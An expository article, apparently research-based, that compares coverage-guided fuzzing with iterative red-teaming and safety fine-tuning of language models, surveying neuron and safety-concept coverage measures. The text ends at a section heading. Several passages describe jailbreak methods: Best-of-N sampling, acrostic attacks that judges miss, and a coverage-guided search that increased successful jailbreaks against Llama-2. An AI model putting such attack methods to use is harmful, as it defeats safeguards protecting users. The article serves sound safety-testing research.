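# Coverage-guided fuzzing and the iterative generation of safety training data for language models

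## How does a coverage-guided fuzzer work, and what would correspond to it in safety training?

A fuzzer tests software by automatically generating inputs, running the program on each one, and recording those that make it crash. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, traces fuzzing to the autumn of 1988, when a storm put noise on the telephone line that one of its authors was using to connect to a UNIX computer. The simplest fuzzers, called blackbox fuzzers, send random data and observe only whether the program crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer, or greybox fuzzer, also records which parts of the program ran on each input. It keeps the inputs that reached new parts and alters them to make later inputs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which appeared in 2013, made this approach popular.

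Developers of large language models similarly search for prompts that produce unsafe replies, train the model to reply better, and search again. After a few rounds, the search tends to find variations on prompts they already have. Fuzzing counters this kind of repetition by rewarding inputs that reach new code, even when nothing breaks. Whether the same method would work for a language model depends on what would count as new, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights and hardly at all from branches in code.

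### The fuzzing loop

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) gives the loop as a short algorithm, described in words below.

1. The tester supplies some starting inputs, the seeds. The stored set of seeds is the corpus. With no seeds to hand, the fuzzer starts from an empty file.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed from the corpus and decides how many variants of it to make.
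3. It mutates the seed. AFL flips bits, adds small numbers, substitutes boundary values such as the largest possible integer, and deletes or inserts blocks of data.
4. It runs the program on the mutant. Beforehand, a compiler has inserted a few extra instructions at every branch of the program (the instrumentation), and these log where the execution went.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer files the mutant as a crashing input.
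6. If the program survives but the log contains something that no earlier input produced, the mutant joins the corpus as a new seed. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.
7. The fuzzer returns to step 2 and carries on until the tester stops it or time runs out.

AFL mutates files almost blindly, without calculating which change would reach a new part of the program. Nearly all of its progress comes from step 6, which selects the files to keep.

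Crashes also need sorting, since one bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs. According to *Technical Details*, the documentation of AFL's successor AFL++, a crash counts as unique if its log contains a transition that no earlier crash had, or lacks one that all earlier crashes shared.

### Edge coverage

Coverage is the number, or the share, of some predefined set of units that a set of inputs has exercised. The obvious unit is a block of code, meaning a run of instructions with no branch inside it. AFL uses edges instead, which are jumps from one block to another. A small program shows why:

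```
A:  read x
    if x is negative:
B:      x = -x
C:  if x is even:
D:      print "even"
E:  stop
```

The input −4 travels A→B→C→D→E and visits every block, so a fuzzer that counted only blocks would have no coverage left to gain. The input 3 travels A→C→E. It reaches no new block, but an edge-counting fuzzer keeps it because the edges A→C and C→E are new. Together, these two inputs cover all six edges. The input −3 travels A→B→C→E, a route no earlier input followed, but the fuzzer discards it because it contains no new edges. Fuzzers ignore new routes by design, because a real program can have far too many to track, while the number of edges stays manageable. AFL++ also gives a security reason for preferring edges to blocks: vulnerabilities more often come from an unexpected transition than from reaching a new block.

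In practice the compiler gives each block a random number. At every jump, the inserted code combines the numbers of the current and previous blocks into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the byte stored there. The fuzzer also uses these counts, but only roughly. It treats a block running twice instead of once as new behavior, but not a loop running 48 times instead of 47. The measurement is approximate even in software, where the units are well defined, because two edges sometimes land on the same position and the fuzzer cannot tell them apart. This happens to about 0.75% of edges in a program with 1,000 branches and to about 30% in one with 50,000.

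The same documentation, labelled rather outdated in its own header, describes a test of how much feedback helps when fuzzing GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to text files. The seed was a dummy text file that exercised 163 edges. With a comparable number of executions, blind fuzzing reached 265 edges, guidance by blocks 1,130, guidance by edges 2,070, and the full AFL method with counts 2,597. Blind fuzzing never got past the first four bytes of a valid edit file, whereas AFL built a complete one in four parts. In a second test, the seed was already a valid edit file and the fuzzer used only simple sequential mutations. The gap narrowed, with blind fuzzing reaching 1,409 edges and AFL 2,040. These results cover one program and come from the tool's own documentation, but they suggest that feedback matters most when the starting material is poor.

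### Finding "bad!"

A toy program that several of these authors use makes the advantage easy to calculate. It reads a four-character string `s` and crashes only on "bad!":

```
if s[0] == 'b':
    if s[1] == 'a':
        if s[2] == 'd':
            if s[3] == '!':
                crash
```

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and let *E* be the expected number of attempts needed for the first success. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected number of further attempts is then still *E*. Hence *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

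A blackbox fuzzer that draws four random bytes has one chance in 256 of getting each byte right. All four must be right in the same try, so the probability of success per try, *p*, is 1/256⁴, and the expected number of tries is 2³², about 4.3 billion.

A coverage-guided fuzzer can start from "good". If each mutation puts a random byte at one of the four positions, chosen at random, the chance of writing "b" in the first position is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1/1,024. After 1,024 tries on average, the fuzzer produces "bood", which passes the first test and exercises a new edge, so the fuzzer stores it. It then takes another 1,024 tries on average to reach "baod", 1,024 more to reach "badd" and 1,024 more to reach "bad!". The total is 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries, roughly a million times fewer than blind search, because the fuzzer can find the four bytes one at a time instead of having to guess them all at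 once. Most mutants of "bood" overwrite the "b" or change nothing useful, but the fuzzer can discard them without losing progress because "bood" stays in the corpus.

One of the generous assumptions behind the figure of 4,096 is that the fuzzer always works on its newest seed. If it picks a seed at random, it picks the newest half the time when there are two seeds, a third of the time when there are three, and so on. The expected total is then 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240, which is close to the figure of about 10,000 that Marcel Böhme gave in a talk for Never Work in Theory. A fuzzer that spends a fixed 65,536 mutants on every seed before moving on, as in an example from Böhme and colleagues, uses about 262,000 in total.

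The mutation rule is also convenient. The *Greybox Fuzzing* chapter of The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook with runnable code, uses a mutator that inserts, deletes and alters characters, often making several changes in a row. In its printed run of 30,000 inputs, the blackbox fuzzer covered two statements of the toy program and the greybox fuzzer covered four. The final greybox corpus was "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", one step short of the crash.

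Most importantly, the program checks one character at a time. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, in the SWEN90006 lecture notes, points out that a programmer could instead compare all four bytes in a single operation. The program would then have only two paths, one for "bad!" and one for every other string. Because "bood" would take the same path as "good", the fuzzer would store nothing, and its search would be no better than a blind one. Coverage helps only when there are intermediate steps towards a failure and the instrumentation can detect them. We cannot assume that unsafe behaviour in a language model is reached through such steps.

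### One round of safety data generation

In safety training, red teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make a model misbehave. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which developers use to teach refusals, among other things. The target model is the one they test and then train. The generator writes the test prompts, and the judge decides whether a reply is unsafe. Either may be a person, but is now usually another model.

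In a typical round, the generator writes a batch of prompts, the target model replies, and the judge labels the replies. For each prompt that drew an unsafe reply, the developer obtains a safe one, which may be a refusal or an answer to the harmless part of the request. The developer then fine-tunes the target model on these prompts and safe replies, and the generator attacks the updated model in the next round.

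In *MART*, a method from Meta, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote out such a loop as an algorithm, which makes it easy to compare with the fuzzer's, although its models are now old. They started with about 2,400 handwritten prompts, each labelled by topic and style of attack, and used around 1,700 of them for training. The generator received a prompt and wrote a similar one. A scoring model rated the safety of the target's reply from 0 to 1. The researchers added prompts whose replies scored low to the generator's training data, so that it would write more like them.

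*MART* fine-tunes the target model on its own replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness, rather than on corrections written for failing prompts. The helpfulness score is meant to limit over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, which safety training often encourages. For example, the filter excluded a curt refusal that scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness. When good replies were scarce, Ge and colleagues generated more, in the first round by putting a safety instruction before the prompt and in the last round by sampling several replies to each prompt.

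Over four rounds, the share of unsafe replies to the held-out handwritten prompts fell from 31.4% to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8%, as measured by the scoring model. On new prompts from the generator, the share was 29.7% in the first round, then 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2%. The project stopped after the fourth round because it had become hard to collect enough training data for another.

Later systems keep this outline but train more of its parts. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the generator, the target and the judge together, and penalizes the generator for repetitive prompts. *ARES* (2026) repairs both the target and the reward model, whose scores steer training.

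### Where the two procedures match

| Fuzzing | Safety training | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Target model | The model samples its output, so the same input can give different results |
| Input | Prompt | Close |
| Seed corpus | Stored prompts | Close, though the store often holds only prompts that have already caused a failure |
| Mutation | Rewriting by the generator | The generator changes wording and meaning where a fuzzer changes bytes |
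| Crash | Unsafe reply | A crash is a fact about the run; "unsafe" is a judgement |
| Crash detector | Judge | The judge makes many more mistakes |
| Duplicate crashes from one bug | Failure type, a class of unsafe replies that developers treat as one defect | No standard rule for grouping |
| Bug fix | Fine-tuning | A fix edits particular lines, while fine-tuning can shift behaviour anywhere |
| Edge coverage | (empty) | No standard unit |

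A language model also takes far longer to produce one reply than the toy program takes to process one input, so a safety team can't fall back on brute force when guidance fails. By the figures in Böhme's talk, his machine runs the toy program on four billion inputs in 6.3 seconds.

The analogy is weak in three places: the sampling of replies, the reliability of the judge, and the empty entry for coverage.

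A model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation involves only the partial compliance category. On average 24.9% of requests changed label, but this falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. The variation also occurred mostly where the rules are unclear. Labels changed often for requests for copyrighted text and rarely for requests about self-harm. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

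Even the lowest of those figures is a problem for a loop that tries each prompt once. Larsen found that, among cases in which a model complied fully at least once in 20 tries, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant reply was two. A prompt that the loop drops as harmless may well get a compliant reply the next time, and a single safe reply after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Fuzzers have a milder form of this problem, so AFL runs every new seed several times to check whether its path through the program changes. A safety loop could also repeat each prompt, but this would take several times as much compute.

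*MART* gives a sense of how wrong the judge can be. Unsafe replies fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the scoring model that selected the training data, but from 17.2% to 8.0% according to human raters on the same test prompts.

An automated judge's false alarms go straight into the training set. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people rechecked 500 replies that such a judge had labelled. It had missed 3 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones, so about one in five of the 226 replies it called unsafe was actually safe. In all 43, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. A loop that treated these replies as failures would train the model not to give its better refusals.

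A search for replies that a judge scores as harmful can also select for the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attack prompts and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. That sample contains only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it leans towards hard cases and can't show how often judges overlook harm. For iterative generation, the more worrying finding concerns Best-of-N, an attack that varies a prompt, collects up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful. The more replies it collects, the more likely it is that the judge wrongly rates a harmless one as harmful, and the paper found that such false positives inflated the attack's success rate. A multi-round loop that rewards its generator for high-scoring failures is prone to the same error.

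A judge can miss nearly all the failures of one kind. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven automated judges on 35,508 replies to Chinese prompts. Attacks that asked for an acrostic were the most successful against the target models, but the judges caught only between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe replies to them. A loop that used any of those judges would record few of these failures and search elsewhere. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a broader weakness of this kind, with judges doing worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harm such as violence.

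The empty entry, the coverage measure, is a gap in the design. More samples and better judges would reduce the other two problems. *PrescientFuzz* (2024), a paper on a newer fuzzer, attributes the difference between blackbox and greybox fuzzing to one added component, the coverage observer and its feedback. The only feedback in the *MART* loop comes from failures. It keeps the prompts that made the model fail and discards the rest. A fuzzer that kept only crashing inputs would have discarded "bood", "baod" and "badd", and would have got near "bad!" only by luck.

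The judge's score can't replace coverage feedback. It measures how unsafe a reply is, and a reply at 0.6 might be a step towards one at 0.2, but it doesn't measure whether the behaviour is new. A generator that follows the score can therefore return to the same weakness indefinitely. The topic and style labels on *MART*'s handwritten prompts come closer to a coverage map. Ge and colleagues used them to pair up examples for the generator's initial training and to make sure that every combination appeared in the test set, but not to decide which new prompts to keep.

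Without a measure of coverage, the final results of a project like *MART* are hard to interpret. When fewer prompts succeed, the target model may have become safer in general, or the generator may have stopped producing new kinds of prompts while whole regions of behaviour remain untested. The drop on handwritten prompts shows that part of the improvement was real, but those prompts came from the same collection as the seeds. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RACC* that safety testing in general relies largely on fixed sets of prompts and lacks systematic criteria for judging whether a set is adequate. Possible units of coverage include the model's individual neurons, directions in its internal activity that track safety concepts, and categories of prompts and replies that can be counted without looking inside the model.

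## Can neuron activations tell us how much of a model's behaviour has been tested?

AFL counts the edges between blocks of code, but the same count would be useless on a language model. Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that turn text into lists of numbers and pass them through a stack of layers, each of which combines them using fixed weights. This code runs almost identically whether the prompt asks for a cake recipe or a bomb recipe, so one prompt covers nearly all of it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 smaller networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malware, and found that ten random inputs ran every line of each network's code.

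A network's activations, the numbers that its units, or neurons, put out, vary from prompt to prompt. The ten inputs strongly activated at most 33% of the neurons in any of the networks, and less than 2% in three large image classifiers. Since this left most neurons for further tests to reach, Pei and colleagues proposed counting strongly activated neurons instead of the edges that a fuzzer counts.

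### Three ways of counting

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one input. For a set of tests *T* and a network with neurons *N*:

NC(*T*) = (number of neurons *n* with activation above *t* for at least one input in *T*) / |*N*|

Suppose a network has four neurons in one layer, and three prompts produce these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
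|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, prompt A covers neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4. Prompt B activates only neuron 1, which is already covered, so a fuzzer would discard it. Prompt C adds neuron 2, so the fuzzer keeps it and coverage rises to 3/4. With a threshold of 0.25, prompt B already covers neuron 2, so the fuzzer keeps B and discards C, even though the network's activations haven't changed. The tester has to choose this threshold, whereas an edge in a program either runs or doesn't. The right value also depends on the model. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at 0.1 for the smallest of its four models and at 50 for the largest.

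Top-*k* coverage avoids the problem of scale by using ranks. It is the share of neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one input:

TKNC(*T*) = (number of neurons in the top *k* of their layer for at least one input in *T*) / |*N*|

With *k* = 1, neuron 1 has the highest activation for prompts A and B and neuron 2 for prompt C, so coverage is 2/4. A finer measure counts patterns, where a pattern is the combination of top neurons across the layers. Even with *k* = 1, Zhou and colleagues found between 1,474 and 1,500 different patterns for 1,500 ordinary questions in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another. Like whole routes through a program, these patterns are new too often to help a fuzzer choose between inputs.

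A third group of criteria uses the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides that range into *k* intervals and counts the intervals that the tests reach. Boundary coverage covers activations outside the range, and strong activation coverage covers only those above it.

Neural Coverage (NLC) drops individual neurons altogether. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced it on the argument that a network's behaviour lies in how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. NLC therefore measures how much the activations in a layer vary, and vary together, over the test set. Write *aᵢ* for the activation of neuron *i*, and let each mean run over all the tests. For a layer of *m* neurons:

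cov(*i*, *j*) = mean of (*aᵢ* − mean *aᵢ*)(*aⱼ* − mean *aⱼ*)

NLC(layer) = (1/*m*²) × the sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over all *i* and *j*

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. If neurons 1 and 2 in the table made up a whole layer, their mean activations would be 0.6 and 0.4, and their variances 0.127 and 0.087. Their covariance would be −0.103, which is negative because one tends to be high when the other is low. The layer's NLC would then be (0.127 + 0.087 + 0.103 + 0.103)/4, or 0.105.

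NLC has no threshold to tune, but it measures the spread of activations rather than the share of a predefined set of units that tests have covered. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two tests that produce activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron have a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the "coverage" falls even though more has been tested. NLC's creators proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 had come first, all four tests would have been kept and the score would be 62.5 instead of 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, the score varied by up to 10.42%. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, and that the score has no maximum,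 so a tester can't tell what share of the testing is done. A generator could still try to increase the score.

### DeepXplore and its critics

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around neuron coverage, runs several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. This saves people from labelling the correct answers. The tool starts with an input that all the networks classify alike and picks one network to push away from the shared answer. It then repeatedly alters the input to increase this quantity:

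(the other networks' total confidence in the shared answer) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the activation of a neuron that no test has yet covered)

Because a network is a smooth function of its input, the tool can calculate which small change will increase the quantity fastest, whereas AFL mutates inputs without this information. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms, and setting λ₂ to zero switches off the search for coverage.

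Pei and colleagues compared the search with and without that last term in three runs starting from 2,000 images of handwritten digits. With the term, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in the first run). They argued that the images it found were more diverse, and that diversity matters more than the number. But they measured diversity as the average pixel difference between a generated image and its starting image. A search can increase that average by changing the images more, without finding more kinds of mistake.

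The better evidence for neuron coverage comes from comparing pairs of images. Each image activated roughly 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had only 46. Neuron activations therefore depend on what the input is about, and this result has held up better than the link between neuron coverage and faults.

Other researchers soon proposed the finer criteria described above, mostly for image classifiers, and criticism soon followed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from searches that were already looking for faults. DeepXplore's formula is open to this objection because its first two terms directly target disagreement. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*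 (2019) compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an input must change before the network changes its answer. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, between −0.16 and −0.29. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural inputs and exposed fewer faults.

Some evidence favours coverage-driven methods. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that they do worse than methods that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer, but that retraining on the gradient-based failures doesn't repair the defects that coverage-driven methods find. If so, coverage-driven methods find fewer failures but partly different ones, and a developer who keeps finding the same failures might well accept that trade-off.

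### Neuron criteria on transformer language models

Nearly all of this work concerned images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, systematically tested the criteria on transformer language models. They first had to define a neuron's activation for a whole text, because a transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and each neuron produces a separate number for every token. They averaged these numbers over all the tokens, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the activations at the last token of the prompt.

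The study tested seven criteria, including NLC with and without the rule for ignoring tests, and a causal criterion based on links between neurons in different layers. Some criteria had several thresholds, which made 11 settings. The main results cover each setting on BERT, T5 and Llama-2, giving 33 configurations. These are old models, with between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were classifying news stories, judging whether a review was positive, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. T5 and Llama-2 also did translation and summarisation.

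Ren and colleagues first tested whether coverage rises with the variety of the tests. They took 5,000 real texts and repeatedly altered a small sample of them to build two artificial sets, one the same size as the original and one larger. A criterion passed if its coverage was highest for the real texts, second highest for the larger artificial set and lowest for the smaller one. The paper reports passes in 26 of the 33 configurations, although in one of these the coverage it gives is slightly higher for the larger artificial set (0.481) than for the real texts (0.479). On translation and summarisation, the criteria passed in 18 of 22 configurations. More than half of all failures came from the two versions of NLC. Others came from thresholds set too low. At a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 real texts activated every neuron in BERT, so a fuzzer using that threshold would get no further feedback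 even if much of BERT's behaviour remained untested.

In the second test, the researchers compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 texts from the same category, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two categories. The criteria ranked the three sets correctly in 30 of 33 configurations. This agrees with the DeepXplore result on digits, where a new kind of content also activated additional neurons.

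Kim and colleagues would object to the first of these tests, whose design comes from the original NLC paper. They dispute that paper's assumption that altered copies of a few inputs must be less diverse than the originals. Using a measure based on activations, they showed that altered copies of 100 well-chosen images kept most of the diversity of an image test set. Their objection is weaker against the second test, where the labels make the difference between the sets clear.

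Neither test involves failures. To find out whether coverage responds to errors, Ren and colleagues made two altered versions of their texts. One had small changes that left the model's answer intact, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had similar changes that produced a wrong answer. For example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made a model treat two different questions as equivalent. They then added each version to the original texts and measured the rise in coverage.

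The failing texts and the harmless ones raised coverage by almost the same amount. In models of Llama-2's type, for example, strong activation coverage rose by 22.6 percentage points with the failing texts and by 21.8 with the harmless ones. Averaged over the configurations, the failing texts added only 0.32 percentage points more (the paper's results section also gives 0.28). By the paper's totals, harmless changes produced about 97% as much new coverage as changes that broke the model. The difference was statistically significant for most criteria other than NLC, so failures do show up in the activations. But a generator that collects new coverage would put nearly all its effort into harmless changes.

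A new input that causes no failure today may still be useful, because it may cause one after the model changes, and in safety training the model changes every round. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, while slightly altered images that the original classifier still handled as before exposed 46. This is only an argument for keeping a varied set of tests, and the two sets differed by just two faulty versions.

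The last experiment was an actual fuzzer. It started with 1,000 texts and created 10,000 variants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. One version chose what to mutate without feedback, and the others kept the variants that increased coverage. The classification results were:

| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 variants | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported |
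| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria raised the share of variants that caused a failure from 15.89% to 20.45%, a respectable relative increase of 29%. The paper's abstract reports this gain as 4.56 points, but the 3.35% figure in its introduction doesn't match any of these results. Plain neuron coverage contributed almost nothing, only 15 extra failures in 10,000 variants. The two criteria based on activations outside the normal range did better, probably because unusual activations often come from unusual text, on which models make more mistakes.

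Translation and summarisation showed the same pattern. Blind mutation lowered the quality score of the models' output by 7.11%, and mutation guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%. The guided run took over two hours. The paper gives no running time for blind mutation, so we can't tell how many failures blind mutation would have found in the time the other versions spent measuring coverage.

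### Harmful prompts do look different

Ren and colleagues studied wrong answers to altered texts, while Zhou and colleagues studied safety directly. At first sight, Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about errors. They began with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 prompts of one of three kinds: paraphrases of questions already in the set, plain harmful requests, or jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded or wrapped in a story or set of instructions to get past a model's refusals.

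Adding paraphrases to the test set increased neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3.2% across the four models, while adding jailbreaks increased it by 15.2%. On Llama-2, the increase was 3.2% for paraphrases, 10.4% for plain harmful requests and 18.9% for jailbreaks. The size of the test set doesn't explain the effect of jailbreaks, because coverage also rose by 5% to 18%, depending on the model, when jailbreaks replaced 500 of the ordinary questions. The differences were much smaller in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and jailbreaks increased coverage there by only 3.0% on average.

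Neuron activations can also be used to detect jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in each layer of the model, and it distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary questions with an average accuracy of 93.6% across three models.

Harmful prompts stood out clearly in Zhou and colleagues' study, while failures added almost no coverage in Ren and colleagues' study, but the two studies compared different things. Ren and colleagues compared nearly identical texts, only one of which fooled the model. Zhou and colleagues compared everyday questions with attacks that differed from them in topic, length and style. They also sorted prompts by source dataset rather than by the model's replies, so a jailbreak that the model refused counted the same as one that worked. Jailbreaks increased coverage even in the two of their four models that had no safety training.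 Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may account for part of the gap.

If we add 500 chess questions to a test set that contains only cookery questions, coverage will rise and a classifier could easily learn to separate the two groups, even if none of the new prompts causes a failure. Adding jailbreaks also introduces a new subject, and this changes the activations. But a safety team that already has thousands of jailbreaks needs to know which of the next thousand will work, so coverage would have to distinguish the ones that work from the ones that don't. The detector isn't evidence that coverage can do this, because the detector learned from labelled examples which activity mattered, whereas a coverage count gives every newly active neuron the same weight.

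Zhou and colleagues ran a small experiment using coverage to generate attacks on Llama-2. They gave GPT-4 five jailbreaks to rewrite and had it produce ten new versions of each per round. In one version of the experiment, the rewrite that added the most coverage became the next seed, and in the other a random rewrite did. The guided search produced 6 successful jailbreaks in the first round and 32 in the fifth, compared with 2 and 12 for the random search. This is a much larger gain than Ren and colleagues found, and it involves real attacks on a chat model, but it comes from a single trial with five seeds and 250 prompts per method on one model from 2023. Coverage may have helped by favouring stranger prompts, which are less likely to resemble anything in the model's safety training. If so, it would be a useful rule of thumb for choosing seeds, but not a measure of how much remains untested.

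### If each neuron had one job

Neuron coverage is most informative if each neuron represents something specific. Pei and colleagues assumed this when they wrote that a neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, independently of the others. But researchers who study the insides of networks have generally thought that individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. If so, we can't tell from a newly covered neuron which concept the tests have reached.

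New support for the older assumption came in late 2026. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main function, and estimated that roughly 90% do in one open language model. Researchers at Anthropic separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If they are right, a list of the neurons that no test has activated becomes much more useful. A developer could look up what those neurons do and write prompts about those subjects, much as a programmer reads a coverage report to find code that no test has run. The criteria would need to change first, because Cammarata's estimate treats positive and negative activations separately. A single neuron may have one role when its activation is high and another when it is well below zero. Neuron coverage with a positive threshold would miss the second role, so it would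 be better to count each neuron as two units.

The tester would still have to decide how strong an activation must be to count. Most of the jobs would also be unrelated to safety. Counting only safety concepts is meant to avoid this second problem, and *RACC* compares one such count with neuron criteria.

Even if each neuron had a clear job, tests that covered every neuron could miss failures that come from combinations. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together, so the tests could miss that the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. Jailbreaks often work by putting a forbidden request into an innocent setting, so a test set could cover the request and the setting separately without trying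 them together. Counting which pairs of neurons have been activated together would reveal the gap, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. Ren and colleagues left out one criterion of this kind because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

An active neuron also doesn't show what the model did with the concept. A neuron for explosives could be just as active when the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb as when it gives instructions. Once a refused request has covered that neuron, a later prompt that gets the instructions would add no coverage for it. In ordinary software, a test can also run a faulty line without triggering the fault, but the fuzzer saves every input that causes a crash, whether or not it adds coverage. A safety loop would likewise have to rely on its judge to catch the unsafe reply.

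## Can coverage be measured on a model's internal safety concepts?

Neuron coverage gives every neuron the same weight, so a test set can raise it simply by covering new topics. Researchers have therefore tried counting only the parts of a model's internal activity related to safety. Wei and colleagues' method, RACC, derives 64 directions from a sample of harmful prompts. Other teams train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into tens of thousands of features, and pick out the features related to harm. Two of these teams also wrote new training data for features that their existing data had never activated, and measured the effect on the trained model.

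### Directions derived from harmful prompts

RACC begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of a safety benchmark. The tester runs each prompt through the target model and records a hidden state, the list of several thousand numbers that one layer passes to the next. Wei and colleagues used layers 15 to 18 of 32-layer models and averaged the coverage scores.

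Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction along which the 100 hidden states differ most. Next it finds the direction at right angles to that one along which they differ most, and so on until there are 64. The score of a prompt *x* on direction *j* is:

*f_j*(*x*) = *v_j*ᵀ(*h*(*x*) − *μ*₀)

Here *h*(*x*) is the prompt's hidden state, *μ*₀ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and *v_j* is the direction. For example, suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, with *μ*₀ = (2, 1) and *v_j* = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the hidden state (7, 6) differs from the average by (5, 5) and scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. A second prompt, with the hidden state (2, 4), differs by (0, 3) and scores 2.4. If the threshold is 5, only the first prompt covers this direction.

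Some of the directions have a recognisable subject. In Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, the prompts with the highest scores on the first direction were about how to spread fake news and manipulate online reviews. Those on the fourth were about how to make weapons at home, and those on the ninth were about self-harm.

RACC uses the scores to compute six coverage criteria, each the share of a set of units that the test prompts cover. Three criteria concern single directions, and the other three concern combinations of directions. Two of the combination criteria use clusters, which RACC finds by sorting the calibration prompts into 32 groups with similar scores.

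| Criterion | Units | A unit is covered if at least one test prompt... |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | 64 directions | scores above 5 on it |
| Top-*k* feature coverage | 64 directions | has it among its two strongest scores |
| Feature intensity coverage | 640 intervals, ten per direction | has a score inside the interval |
| Semantic cluster coverage | 32 clusters | is closer to this cluster's centre than to any other |
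| Pairwise concept coverage | 2,016 pairs of directions | scores above 2.5 on both |
| Cluster boundary coverage | 32 clusters | is closest to this cluster but more than 8 units from its centre |

Counting pairs of neurons is impractical, but 64 directions form only 2,016 pairs, so a tester could check whether any prompt has combined, say, deception with self-harm.

The thresholds cause the same problem here as they do for neurons. On Qwen2.5, one of the three models that Wei and colleagues tested, the starting test set already covered 99% to 100% of the directions and nearly all the pairs, so neither criterion could give a fuzzer much more feedback. They also offer a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration prompts, for example at the 90th percentile of those prompts' scores.

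The sign of a direction score is also arbitrary, because principal component analysis finds a line through the data but doesn't determine which end is positive. In the two-number example, a prompt with the hidden state (−3, −4) would score −7 and cover nothing, although it is as far from the average as the prompt that scored 7. If the software had returned the opposite direction, the two scores would be swapped and the other prompt would cover nothing.

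### Three requirements and how RACC meets them

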